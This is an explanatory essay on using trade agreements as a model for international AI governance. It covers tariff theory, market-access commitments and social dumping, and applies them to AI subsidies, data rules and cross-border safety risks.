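# Trade agreements as a model for international AI agreements

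## What the comparison claims

A trade agreement is a treaty in which each government gives up some of its power to tax or block imports because the others do the same. Trade agreements have gone further than agreements in any other field in getting states to limit their own economic policies because of the effects on other countries. Several economists, lawyers and AI governance researchers have proposed governing artificial intelligence either through new agreements modeled on trade treaties or through the trade treaties themselves. Writers on the subject do not always say which they mean.

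### The parts of a trade agreement

The oldest part of a trade agreement is the tariff commitment. A tariff is a tax on imports, and a government that "binds" its tariff on bicycles at 10 per cent promises not to charge more, though it may charge less. Negotiators call this promise a concession and expect one of roughly equal value in return, an exchange known as reciprocity. The exporting country gains market access, meaning the volume of sales its producers can expect abroad, given the tariffs and internal rules there. If a government breaks its promise, the injured country may retaliate by withdrawing concessions of equal value.

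Two rules of equal treatment protect the bargain. Most-favoured-nation treatment obliges a member to give every other member the best terms it gives to anyone, so a lower tariff on Japanese bicycles must also apply to Brazilian ones. Once a foreign bicycle has crossed the border, national treatment forbids the government from taxing or regulating it more harshly than a domestic one. Without this rule, a government could cut its tariff and then impose a special sales tax on foreign bicycles. National treatment is also more relevant to AI, since governments act on AI mostly through internal regulation and seldom through tariffs.

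Both rules had appeared in treaties between pairs of countries long before the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 applied them to a whole group of countries. The GATT was the smaller of two plans. The legal scholar Shaffer recalls in *Addressing the Negative Externalities of Trade* that a draft Havana Charter would have set up an International Trade Organization to deal with trade and labour together, and that governments settled for the GATT when it became clear that the US Congress would not approve the Charter. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995 and added agreements on services and intellectual property and a procedure for binding rulings on disputes.

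The trade system's large membership has made it slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) report in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut in the round that began in 1986.

Partly for that reason, much of the newer law is in regional and bilateral agreements, whose members give one another better terms than outsiders get. WTO law allows this as an exception to most-favoured-nation treatment. Some of these agreements already affect AI. Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, points to the CPTPP, a pact among Pacific countries, and the USMCA, which joins the United States, Mexico and Canada. Under both, governments promise to let data flow across borders and not to demand a program's source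 code as a condition of entering their market. These promises have exceptions, such as a USMCA provision that lets a regulator or court require source code for a specific investigation.

### What an AI agreement might bind

A binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, involve different commitments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists common safety standards, audits to check compliance, control of inputs such as advanced chips, and wider access to leading systems for countries that cannot build them. Governments could also be required to share information about new capabilities and safety incidents.

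The most far-reaching proposals would limit AI training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train advanced AI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines a more gradual option, the framework convention, which is a treaty that starts with loosely specified duties and makes them specific through later protocols.

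None of these promises is much like a tariff binding. A tariff is a published number, and an exporter who pays too much at customs knows it the same day. A promise not to train a model above some size concerns what happens inside a data centre, which foreign traders have no reason to visit. Ho and colleagues think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, though they have some hope because the great powers may share an interest in safe systems.

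### Three routes across a border

The case for any such treaty starts from spillovers, or externalities, which are effects of one country's policy or activity on another that the first country has no reason to consider. Spillovers can cross borders in three ways, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

A country's policies can hurt foreign producers through prices. When a large importer puts a tariff on steel, its buyers order less, and foreign mills cut their prices to keep some of the business, so they bear part of the tax. Subsidies can also hurt producers abroad. Most Canadian timber stands on public land, and American complainants allege that the government sells it too cheaply, which lets Canadian lumber undercut American lumber. *AI and International Trade* (Goldfarb and Trefler, 2017) identifies access to public data as a similar subsidy for AI. The government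 of Ontario provides most health care in the province and so holds unusually rich records on 14 million people. If it gave domestic firms privileged access to those records, it would be subsidizing them indirectly, and foreign competitors would lose sales even though no tariff had changed.

**Competition in standards.** One country's weak rules can lead another to relax its own. An employer under strict labour law can threaten to close its plant and open another where protections are weaker, and Shaffer argues that this threat strengthens capital against both workers and governments. If many governments relax their laws to keep plants, they can all end up with lower standards than they want, an outcome known as a race to the bottom.

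Goldfarb and Trefler expect the same pressure on privacy law. AI needs data, so lax rules on collecting it give young domestic firms a head start, and in some of the growth models they review, the whole industry could move to the laxest country. Their best evidence is an earlier study by Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker of a European privacy rule that took effect in 2004. Online advertising in Europe became about 65 per cent less effective, compared with its earlier level and with advertising elsewhere, mainly in the United States. That is a large loss, but it was in advertising, and it shows only that a strict rule can hurt business. A race to the bottom also requires governments to weaken their own rules to win the business back, which needs separate evidence.

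The first two routes often overlap. Goods made under weak labour law are cheap, and Shaffer classes the resulting fall in foreign wages as an effect transmitted through prices. The harm is market-mediated as long as only wages and sales change, and becomes competition in standards when the foreign government starts to change its own rules in response.

One country's AI can harm another directly. Similarly, a factory that makes goods for export may pollute a river that runs into the next country, harming people downstream whether or not they buy the goods. Ho and colleagues give the AI equivalents. Systems can already reinvent dangerous chemicals and help write malware that threatens critical infrastructure, and malicious actors could use either against targets anywhere. Accidents could also have global consequences as companies and governments use more capable systems in higher-stakes settings.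 Because these harms can reach a country that has never traded with the developer, it cannot protect itself at customs, which is the main reason to doubt that tools made for trade will carry over.

Shaffer also recognises moral externalities. For example, consumers who gain from the low price of goods made by forced labour are complicit in that labour. These externalities fit none of the three routes, because nothing harmful has to reach the importing country, but they explain some of the labour provisions now in trade agreements.

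Following the economist Ronald Coase, Shaffer points out that externalities are reciprocal. One country's lax rule burdens its trading partner, and the partner's ban on the resulting goods burdens the first country. In AI, this produces two opposite complaints. Meltzer's reasons for cooperation include the costs that one country's AI regulation imposes on innovation and use elsewhere, which is a complaint about too much regulation, or at least too many kinds of it. Someone who fears AI-enabled weapons worries that other countries regulate too little.

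Trade agreements have dealt with the first complaint much more often. Goldfarb and Trefler show this for privacy, where American negotiators in 2017 treated strict Canadian rules as disguised protection, although such rules mostly hamper a country's own firms. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a forerunner of the CPTPP, included a passage on making privacy regimes compatible, but it committed members only to "endeavor" and "explore", words that usually have no legal force.

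### Who draws the comparison, and for what

Goldfarb and Trefler wrote early, as trade economists studying AI as an industry. Their two subjects were regulation and strategic trade policy, the theory that a government can sometimes gain by subsidising or sheltering its own firms in an industry where large scale brings high profits. They concluded that the theory suits AI only if scale matters and knowledge does not spread quickly abroad, because if it does, the subsidy benefits foreign rivals too. They wanted trade talks to aim for harmonised privacy rules. They were not concerned with catastrophic risk, so their paper supports the analogy for the first two routes but does not bear on the third.

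Cihon, Maas and Kemp examined the WTO as an institution when they asked whether one central body or many should govern AI. They were struck by its power even outside trade. Drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures altogether for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. They weighed this power against the slowness of large negotiations and the danger of locking in a bad design, and did not favor either option.

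*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contributes the idea of using market access for enforcement. According to the summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, an international body would certify each country's regulation of civilian AI, and members would shut uncertified countries out of valuable trade. The proposal does not cover military AI. It uses trade only for enforcement, and its institutions are modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime rather than on the WTO.

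Meltzer, writing for the Brookings Institution, takes the comparison most literally. He would have governments cooperate on AI through existing trade agreements and economic forums. New trade commitments could, for example, oblige members to base domestic AI rules on international standards, as a WTO agreement already does for goods. That agreement does not cover services, though companies deliver much of their AI as a service over the internet. Meltzer thinks the WTO is unlikely to deliver the cooperation that AI needs, given its own troubles and the rivalry between states. He also acknowledges that trade agreements and economic forums may not suit questions of alignment (whether an AI system's goals match those of people) or national security.

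A commentary in Tech Policy Press reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, arguing that because AI has no counterpart to the WTO, bilateral trade agreements could become the main way countries shape AI rules. The agreement between China and Mauritius, signed in 2019, was one of the first such agreements to mention AI.

The most recent comparison is also the least developed. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with co-leads at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, discusses trade alongside nuclear safety, climate, public health, and aviation and shipping. It mentions the GATT in a footnote and a table. It uses trade to show the value of clear, impartial and enforceable dispute settlement, and it warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. It does not explain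 why governments submit to trade rulings, though their willingness to do so is the feature one would most like to transfer to AI agreements.

### Rival models

Only a minority of proposals for international AI agreements use trade as their model. Nuclear governance is the most common model, especially in proposals about catastrophic risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it, many of them as a model for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency or for controls on chips like those on fissile material. Aviation offers common technical standards and audits of how well states apply them. Climate governance offers a scientific panel and a framework convention. It is also a cautionary example because, according to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement's legal obligations so that the United States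 could join without a Senate vote.

The usual objection to such borrowing is that AI is too different, because it is a general-purpose technology and much of it is privately held and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, because people can still learn from a policy that worked in one field but would fail in another, provided that somebody works out why. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that officials and experts had proposed many institutional analogies for AI but seldom examined in detail how relevant they were.

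The trade comparison has to be examined one mechanism at a time. The first question is whether the mechanism can handle the kind of harm involved. A mutual tariff cut removes a harm that travels through prices, but it does nothing about a pathogen designed with a model's help. The second question is whether the parties have what the mechanism needs to work. A threat to close one's market has little effect unless the other side wants to sell there, and a reciprocal bargain needs concessions from both sides. Cihon and colleagues noted that central regimes for new technologies make slow progress when a few states hold clearly unequal stakes, and in 2020 they already judged that AI closely matched that description.

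## How trade agreements handle harm that travels through prices

Foreign producers bear part of the cost of a large country's tariff, and its government has no reason to count their share, so it sets the tariff higher than it would if it did. When other large countries do the same, all of them can end up worse off. *An Economic Theory of GATT* (Staiger and Bagwell 1999) builds a general account of trade agreements on this problem. Economists call it the terms-of-trade theory, because the tariff changes the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. The theory covers market-mediated spillovers, which reach other countries through prices, and it is precise enough to identify which AI policies it applies to.

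### A tariff game

In this invented example, Northland imports all its bicycles from Southland, whose factories sell nowhere else. Without a tariff, Northlanders buy 50,000 bicycles a year at $500 each. For every $10 the price rises, they buy 1,000 fewer, and for every $10 less the factories receive, the factories make 1,000 fewer.

Northland now charges a tariff of $200 per bicycle. If the factories kept their price at $500, buyers would pay $700 and would buy only 30,000 bicycles, far fewer than the factories want to sell. So the factories cut their price. The market settles at 40,000 bicycles. Buyers pay $600 for each one and the factories receive $400, so each side bears half of the tariff.

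Northland's treasury collects $8 million, half from Southland's factories and half from Northland's buyers. The people in Northland who would have bought a bicycle at $500 but now go without lose another $0.5 million. Northland therefore gains $3.5 million overall. Southland loses $4.5 million, so the two countries together are $1 million poorer.

But Southland buys wine from Northland on the same terms and can tax it in the same way. The table shows each country's yearly gain from trade in millions of dollars, with Northland's figure first.

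| | Southland: no tariff | Southland: tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Northland: no tariff | 25, 25 | 20.5, 28.5 |
| Northland: tariff | 28.5, 20.5 | 24, 24 |

Northland is $3.5 million better off with a tariff whatever Southland does, and Southland is in the same position. If they act independently, both impose tariffs and each gets 24, although each would get 25 if neither imposed one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

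The dilemma disappears if Southland's factories can sell as many bicycles as they like elsewhere at $500. Northland is then what economists call a small country, meaning its purchases do not move the world price. The factories have no reason to give it a discount, so Northland's buyers pay the full $700 and buy 30,000 bicycles. The buyers lose $8 million, and the treasury collects only $6 million, all of it from Northlanders.

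A small country may want a tariff, perhaps to keep a local industry alive. Staiger (2021) points out in *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century* that a world of small countries could have many tariffs and still have no problem for a trade agreement to solve, because all the harm from each tariff would fall on the country that imposed it. The case for a trade agreement therefore does not depend on the case for free trade.

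### The general version

Staiger's model makes room for governments with all sorts of motives. He writes a government's welfare as W(p, q), where p is the price of the imported good at home and q is its price on the world market, before the tariff. The home price determines who gains and who loses inside the country, and a government may care about that because of jobs in one region, national security or votes. Staiger assumes only that, for a given home price, the government prefers a lower world price, since the country then pays foreigners less for its imports. A government acting alone raises its tariff t until a further increase would bring it nothing:

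(∂W/∂p)(dp/dt) + (∂W/∂q)(dq/dt) = 0

The part with p covers all the effects through the home price, and the part with q is the gain at foreigners' expense. In a small country, the tariff doesn't change q (dq/dt = 0), so the q part is zero. In a large country, the tariff lowers q, which the government likes, so the q part is positive and raises the tariff above the level the government would choose for domestic reasons alone.

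If both governments ignored the q part, they would reach what Staiger and Bagwell call the political optimum. At that point, no change in tariffs could help one government without hurting the other. Tariffs may still be well above zero if the governments have strong domestic reasons for them.

Reciprocity can move governments toward that point. If Northland alone drops its tariff, it loses $3.5 million. If both countries drop their tariffs, the bicycle factories and the winemakers each receive $500 again instead of $400, and neither country's terms of trade change. Each country still gains $1 million, because people buy bicycles and wine that the tariffs had made too expensive. Reciprocity also discourages later increases. If Southland answers a new tariff with an equal one, Northland takes $4 million from the bicycle factories, but its own winemakers pay $4 million to Southland's treasury.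 Northland then faces the choice of a small country, as Staiger puts it, because it can no longer shift the cost abroad. The bargain holds only if the two governments expect to keep trading, because in a single round neither could count on the other's response.

The 1930s looked much like the bottom right of the table. The Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930 raised average American tariffs from 38 to 52 per cent, and the other major powers soon had tariffs of around 50 per cent too. From 1934 the United States negotiated tariffs down country by country, making 29 such agreements by 1947. By the time governments had carried out the last GATT round, average tariffs on industrial goods were below 4 per cent.

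Most-favoured-nation treatment means charging all suppliers of a good the same tariff. In this theory, each good then has a single world price, and a tariff can harm other countries only through that price. The rule also protects the value of a concession, which is worth much less if the importer can later offer a rival supplier better terms. France experimented with dropping the rule after the First World War, but its negotiating partners kept demanding equal treatment, and it had returned to the rule by 1927. The drawback is that countries outside a negotiation get the lower tariff without giving anything in return. American negotiators limited this by bargaining over each product mainly with its chief supplier.

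### Evidence that governments use their market power

Many economists doubted that this mattered in practice, since officials could hardly know how foreign suppliers would respond to each tariff, and most countries looked too small to move world prices. *Optimal Tariffs and Market Power* (Broda, Limão and Weinstein, 2008) was the first direct test. It used tariffs that 15 countries, including China, Russia and Taiwan, had set before WTO rules constrained them, because the tariffs of WTO members already reflect years of bargaining.

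An importing country has a lot of market power over a good if foreign suppliers will accept a much lower price before they sell less of it. In the simplest version of the theory, the country's best tariff equals the inverse of the suppliers' elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity they sell when the price changes by 1 per cent. To measure market power for each good, Broda and colleagues estimated more than 12,000 of these elasticities, mostly from trade data for 1994 to 2003. Even small countries had some market power, because transport costs split the world into regional markets and many goods have no close substitute.

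They found that tariffs were about 9 percentage points higher on goods where a country had medium or high market power than on goods where it had little. That gap is very large, given that the typical country's average tariff was about 10 per cent, but its size depends on the method. A plain comparison of goods within each country gives a gap of only 1 to 1.5 points. The larger figure comes from a technique that predicts a country's market power in a good from other countries' market power in the same good, to reduce the effect of measurement errors and omitted causes.

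The strongest evidence comes from the United States, which negotiates the tariffs it charges WTO members but sets them as it likes for the few countries without most-favoured-nation status. The unnegotiated tariffs averaged about 30 per cent and were 21 to 27 percentage points higher on goods where the United States had market power. The negotiated tariffs averaged less than 4 per cent, and Broda and colleagues found no significant relationship between them and market power. One would expect this pattern if negotiation had removed the motive to exploit that power.

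Staiger notes, however, that several studies of the tariffs the United States introduced during the first Trump administration cast doubt on the claim that foreigners paid part of them, at least in the short run. If foreign suppliers do not cut their prices, a tariff brings no terms-of-trade gain, and the government must have another reason for imposing it.

### Binding a government against its own lobbies

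Some economists think the important conflict is domestic. In *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (1998), Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare ask why the government of a small country, which has no terms-of-trade motive, would sign away the right to protect an industry.

Their answer depends on investors acting before the lobby does. Suppose that bicycle makers can win a tariff by lobbying. Investors expect this and build too many bicycle factories and too little of everything else. The factories are already built when the lobby offers its political contributions, so it compensates the government only for the harm the tariff will do from then on, not for the wasted investment. A government that foresees this may prefer to rule out tariffs in advance with a treaty, even though it then loses the contributions. It is most likely to do so if it bargains badly with lobbies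 and would get little from them anyway.

The two accounts are compatible, and Staiger sets the domestic motive aside without rejecting it. In the seven countries for which they had production data, Broda and colleagues found that both market power and lobbying affected tariffs. A typical difference in market power between goods had about 1.6 times the effect of a typical difference in their measure of lobbying. But this shows only what drives tariffs when there is no agreement. A government could have high tariffs because of its market power and still join an agreement mainly to escape pressure from its lobbies.

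### Why domestic rules can stay domestic

A government that has agreed to cap its tariff can still hurt foreign sellers by subsidizing its own firms or by setting a safety test that foreign bicycles fail. In a model by the economist DeRemer, governments want to do this because politically powerful exporters press for tariff cuts so deep that domestic firms lose more than consumers gain. Governments then help those firms through disguised protection.

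In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (2001), Bagwell and Staiger argued that governments don't need to negotiate over every domestic rule that affects trade if they can secure market access itself.

To see why, suppose Northland now has bicycle makers of its own. If it relaxes a costly workplace rule, they can produce more cheaply, imports fall, and Southland's factories have to cut their price just as they did under the tariff. Southland's only stake in the workplace rule is the lost sales. If Northland has promised a certain amount of market access and must make up any shortfall, for example by lowering a tariff, the change in the rule no longer costs Southland anything. The rule's costs and benefits then all fall on Northland, so the agreement can let it choose the rule that suits it.

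The result also applies when Northland tightens a rule. A stricter workplace rule raises costs for Northland's own makers, so imports rise above the level Northland promised. Northland should then be free to raise its tariff until imports return to that level. Otherwise it may decide against the stricter rule because it cannot protect its firms from the extra imports.

This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that one country's rules affect another only through trade. Staiger says his framework can include almost any domestic aim, as long as it involves no cross-border spillovers outside the market. Someone must also be able to tell how much market access a government promised and how much of it a new rule has taken away. Finally, supply and demand must set prices in a market with many buyers and sellers.

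Staiger thinks the last assumption has become less reliable. Much trade now consists of specialised parts, such as those for the Boeing Dreamliner, and the makers of these parts have few other customers. Buyer and seller therefore bargain over the price, and domestic policies as well as tariffs can shift it in one side's favour. If Staiger is right, an agreement limited to border measures and their close substitutes may not be enough, and governments may have to negotiate over domestic policies directly. Makers of custom AI chips, who design a product for one or two large customers, seem to be in a similar position.

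Trade law has a procedure that resembles the 2001 result. Under the GATT, a government can complain that another has "nullified or impaired" a benefit by harming the first country's trade in a way that nobody could reasonably have anticipated when the two negotiated the concession. Most complainants also allege that the other government has broken a rule, but a government bringing a non-violation complaint alleges only the loss.

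Chile brought an early case of this kind against Australia, which had subsidised two competing fertilisers and then ended the subsidy only on the one from Chile. In 1950 a GATT working party found that Australia had broken no rule but had upset the competitive position that Chile could have expected when it negotiated. A government that loses such a case may keep its measure, but it owes the other side an adjustment, such as a tariff cut on another product. This is close to what the theory recommends, because it protects market access and leaves the choice of rule to the government. But governments have seldom used the procedure and have won few of these cases.

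**Agreements on the rules themselves.** Many recent trade agreements nevertheless try to align regulations. Grossman, McCalman and Staiger offer a reason in *The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (2021). In their model, firms adapt their products to local tastes, and their fixed costs rise as the versions for different markets differ more. A government can write product rules that favour the versions its own firms already make, so that production moves to its territory. National treatment does not prevent this, because the product rules apply equally to domestic and foreign firms. Mutual recognition does, because each country has to admit products that meet the exporting country's standard.

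Mutual recognition is enough only if a product affects nobody but its buyer. If it also affects other people in the buyer's country, as a noisy motorcycle does, an efficient agreement must coordinate the details of regulation. Bagwell and Staiger's 2001 result therefore does not hold for every harm that arrives through trade.

### What the theory covers in AI

Several AI policies, including subsidies, fit the theory well. If a government agrees to let foreign AI services into its market and then pays its own developers to undercut them, the subsidy takes back some of the market access that the agreement granted. Goldfarb and Trefler noted in 2017 that governments were already spending freely on AI clusters, such as the Vector Institute in Toronto, hoping to shift the industry toward favoured regions. These subsidies harm countries with their own AI developers, but countries that only buy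 AI services benefit from lower prices, so only a few governments are likely to complain.

Trade agreements can also address discriminatory AI rules. If a government has promised national treatment for a service, a licensing test that applies only to foreign models clearly breaches that promise. A test that applies to everyone but requires records that only domestic firms keep is harder to challenge on that basis, and a guarantee of market access would help.

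Data localisation duties, which require a company to store or process data inside the country, work in a similar way. A foreign developer may have to rent or build extra data centres, while a domestic competitor already has them. Goldfarb and Trefler list localisation among the rules that could serve as disguised protection, but it can also have legitimate purposes. Under the 2001 result, a tribunal would ask how far foreign sales had fallen below what the other side could reasonably expect, and would not have to determine the government's purpose. The government could keep its rule if it offset the shortfall.

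That question is much harder to answer for AI than for fertiliser. A government that negotiated a services agreement in the 1990s had no expectations about selling language models. The market also changes so quickly that a tribunal would struggle to estimate what sales would have been without the rule.

The industry also differs from the competitive markets in the basic theory. Goldfarb and Trefler give the example of search engines. Google's lead over Microsoft matters because many searches are rare and Google sees more of them, even though both have billions of searches and extra data improves predictions more and more slowly. Better results bring more users, who bring more data. They concluded that trade theory had no models that suited this environment. The later model of Grossman and colleagues comes nearer, since it has fixed costs and governments competing for firms, but it does not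 include this feedback from data.

The model suggests where agreements on AI regulation could be useful. A developer that has to build a separate version of its system for each country pays an extra fixed cost for each version. If a medical chatbot's mistakes harm only the people who use it, mutual recognition might be enough. If the chatbot also spreads false health advice among people who never chose to use it, governments would have reason to agree on common rules. In either case, the product has to enter a country before it can do harm there, so the importing government can regulate it on entry.

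Catastrophic accidents and misuse, by contrast, can harm other countries without changing prices. Suppose Southland lets a developer skip safety tests, which saves the developer $1 million a year. The resulting model makes it easier for criminals to attack hospitals in Northland, at an expected cost of $3 million a year (again, the numbers are invented). Northland's exports and import prices are unchanged, and it may never have bought anything from the developer.

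In the notation above, Northland's welfare is now W(p, q, r), where r is the risk that Southland's policy creates. A market-access commitment affects q. Even if it removed every terms-of-trade motive, Southland would still have no reason to consider how r affects Northland. A non-violation complaint by Northland would fail because Northland has lost no trade. If Northland retaliated by relaxing its own safety tests, it would increase the danger to both countries.

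Staiger makes the same distinction in discussing climate change. Because a tariff does its harm through market prices, an agreement can change how the harm is passed on, by requiring the same tariff for every supplier or by matching each increase with an equal one. He considers this far more difficult, perhaps impossible, for a harm that travels through the atmosphere. The harm from an AI-enabled attack doesn't travel through prices either, so negotiators would have to limit the dangerous activity itself, by agreeing on safety tests or on what developers may train. The 2001 result would leave these domestic choices to each government.

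The commitment theory applies better to AI, since it does not require a spillover. A government that wants strict safety tests but expects its developers to pressure it into weakening them could commit to the tests by treaty. It would still need someone to object if it broke its promise. In trade, exporters notice lost sales and ask their government to complain. But when a government quietly relaxes a safety test, foreign companies may lose nothing, and those that sell in its market may even welcome the change.

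## Social dumping: weak standards as a cost advantage

A government that relaxes a rule at home may make its exports cheaper. When the rule protects workers or the environment, foreign competitors often call this social dumping. The phrase comes from an older part of trade law, where dumping means selling a product abroad for less than it costs to make or less than it sells for at home. An importing country may put an extra duty on dumped goods if they injure its own industry. But investigators look only at prices, so this law does not help a competitor who complains that a shirt is cheap because the factory has no fire exits.

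### What counts as unfair

In an interview for Epicenter's *Striking a Balance*, the economist Dani Rodrik defines social dumping as using repressive or exploitative labour, environmental or other social conditions to gain a competitive advantage in trade. On this definition, the source of the advantage is what makes it unfair. Exporting shirts that are cheap because workers produce little per hour and earn little would not count as social dumping, but it would if wages were low because the police break up unions.

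European governments have used the term more broadly. *A Race to the Bottom?* (Olney 2013) recounts how the American company Hoover moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon, France, to Cambuslang, Scotland, in 1993. Britain was advertising its flexible rules on hiring and firing, and a Hoover executive said that France's higher non-wage labour costs had been a factor. The French government called this social dumping and asked the European Commission to investigate. It complained that Britain had offered weaker protection to win the plant, which can be unfair even if nobody is repressed.

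An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, rejects the idea of social dumping. It quotes a European Union website acknowledging that the term has no clear, universally accepted definition, and argues that the charge amounts to selling at a price that producers in rich countries do not match, which benefits consumers. The French government would therefore call the Hoover move social dumping, Rodrik would consider it a doubtful case, and the Cato Institute would see it as ordinary competition.

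Shaffer points out that competition always costs some producers money and becomes a labour-rights issue only when people judge it unfair. That judgement can vary with a country's circumstances. Child labour, for example, may be judged differently in a rich country than in one where families depend on their children's income.

### How the idea entered labour and trade law

The argument is older than any trade agreement now in force. According to Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (2022), the French finance minister Jacques Necker set out its basic logic in 1788. Shaffer also finds it in W.E.B. Du Bois's history of the American Civil War and its aftermath. Du Bois wrote that Northern white workers came to oppose slavery mainly because they feared competition would reduce them to the level of slaves.

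In 1919 the founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO) wrote in the preamble to its constitution that a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle to other nations that want to improve their own. The drafters of the Havana Charter went further and included a duty to act against unfair labour conditions, particularly in export industries, but the Charter never entered into force. The GATT has an exception for the products of prison labour but no general labour standard.

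In the 1990s the United States and several European governments tried to add a "social clause" to the trade system. Developing countries resisted because low labour costs were one of their main advantages. At Singapore in 1996, WTO members promised to observe core labour standards but named the ILO as the body to deal with them, and rejected using them for protectionism. The ILO can investigate and criticise but has few ways to enforce anything, so supporters of a social clause turned to regional and bilateral agreements.

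### Two countries and one safety rule

Suppose, again with invented numbers, Northland and Southland both make shirts to sell to the rest of the world, and both require guards on cutting machines. In each country, the guards cost the factories $20 million a year and prevent injuries that the government values at $30 million, so the rule has a net benefit of $10 million a year. But foreign buyers choose the cheapest shirts. If only one country has the rule, it loses business worth $25 million a year to the other.

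The table shows each country's yearly gain in millions of dollars, compared with having no rule in either country. Northland's figure comes first.

| | Southland: guards | Southland: no guards |
|---|---|---|
| Northland: guards | 10, 10 | −15, 25 |
| Northland: no guards | 25, −15 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one over tariffs. Both governments drop a rule they wanted and end up with nothing, although each country would have $10 million a year if both had kept it. A treaty that required guards in both countries would leave both better off.

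Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but Southland is poorer and its government values the prevented injuries at $8 million instead of $30 million, perhaps because the same money would save more lives if spent on clinics. The guards then cost Southland $12 million more than they are worth to it, even if Northland has them too and no business moves. Southland drops the rule, and Northland does too because it would still lose the same orders by keeping it.

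The two cases look the same from outside: unguarded machines, cheap shirts, and a Northland government that says it cannot afford a rule it wants. Northland's complaint is equally real in both. But in the second case, a treaty requiring guards everywhere would cost Southland $12 million and bring Northland only $10 million, so Northland could not win Southland's consent even by handing over its whole gain.

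One way to tell the cases apart is to offer the treaty, which Southland would sign in the first case and refuse in the second. But this test can fail, because a government that does not answer to its workers may value preventing their injuries much less than the workers do. Its refusal would then reflect repression, although it would look like the refusal of a poor country with more urgent needs.

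### The case against the complaint

Paul Krugman argued in 1997 that the economist's case for free trade is essentially unilateral, meaning that a country gains from trading freely whatever other countries do. The Cato Institute essay relies on this argument. People who buy cheap foreign shirts gain regardless of why the shirts are cheap. The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati has long defended differences in standards as a legitimate result of differences in income and priorities. On this view, they are part of a country's comparative advantage, which lies in the goods it can make relatively cheaply. Bhagwati also doubted that a race to the bottom was happening. Olney reports that Bhagwati's 2007 survey found no evidence that weak labour standards attract multinational companies.

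The second version of the example supports Krugman and Bhagwati, at least for Southland, but the first does not. In the first, Northland loses orders in third markets and a rule it would have liked to keep, and cheaper imports restore neither.

Rodrik gives a different reply, which would hold even if trade made the country as a whole richer. In a blog post, *Trade, redistribution, and social dumping*, he accepts that the domestic market destroys far more jobs than trade does, but he objects to trade that redistributes income in ways people can legitimately see as unfair. An employer who undercuts a rival by breaking labour law at home faces a penalty, while one who does the same from abroad may not. In correspondence quoted in HuffPost UK's *Globalisation Is In Crisis. How Should We Respond?*, he says that workers who lose their jobs this way deserve more than a handout. *Making Globalization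 More Inclusive* (Rodrik, 2018) adds that promises of compensation are not credible, because governments make them before trade opens and have less reason to keep them afterwards.

Developing countries suspect, with some reason, that labour rights are a pretext for keeping out their goods. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, expect campaigns for import restrictions to unite human rights groups with unions and companies that just want less foreign competition. The workers' grievances may still be real, but these alliances give an importing government a motive to find violations in whichever industry its own producers want to protect.

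Restrictions can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. Shaffer notes that export factories generally pay more and offer better conditions than companies that sell only at home. Workers who lose those jobs may end up in informal work, where conditions are much worse. The United States harmed an apparel industry that employed mostly women when it withdrew trade preferences from Swaziland (now Eswatini) over workers' rights.

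In The New Dawn's *A Progressive Logic of Trade*, Rodrik argues that rules more sensitive to social concerns in rich countries do not inherently conflict with growth in poor ones. He sketches a possible exchange in *Put globalization to work for democracies* (2016). Rich countries could put tariffs on goods made under substandard labour or environmental conditions, and in return developing countries could subsidise some of their industries. A garment worker who has lost her job, however, would gain only if the subsidised industry hired people like her.

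### Rodrik's safeguard

WTO members can already impose a temporary barrier, known as a safeguard, when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry, even if the imports are fairly traded. Rodrik would widen this right to let countries also restrict imports that undermine their own social standards. In *Trade Restrictions Won't Work*, Peters says the scheme would let a government restrict trade with countries that violate minimum labour or environmental standards, after public hearings on what counts as unfair trade.

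The scheme has two filters against ordinary protectionism. First, the complaint must concern a practice that people in the importing country would reject at home. A foreign company's lower wages would not be enough if they merely reflected lower productivity. Second, Rodrik wants the hearing to include importers, exporters and consumer groups, so that an industry seeking protection has to persuade the people who would pay for it. An industry with a weak case might find this much harder than completing a form about prices.

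However, the hearing would take place in Northland and apply Northland's norms, which unguarded machines violate in both versions of the example. The procedure can distinguish low wages from practices that Northlanders find unacceptable, but it cannot show whether Southland is trapped in a race or is poor and has other priorities.

Rodrik could reply that it does not need to, because the safeguard would protect Northland's standards and leave Southland free to choose its own. In *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, he sees a strong case for international rules only for global commons, such as the climate, and for "beggar-thy-neighbor" policies, which benefit one country only by harming others. He thinks many current trade disputes involve neither.

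The drawback of this modest approach is that a safeguard works only at the border of the country that uses it. It would help Northland's shirtmakers keep their domestic customers, but in the example they sell all their shirts abroad. Northland could not stop the race by closing its own market, so it would need either Southland's agreement or the help of the countries that buy the shirts.

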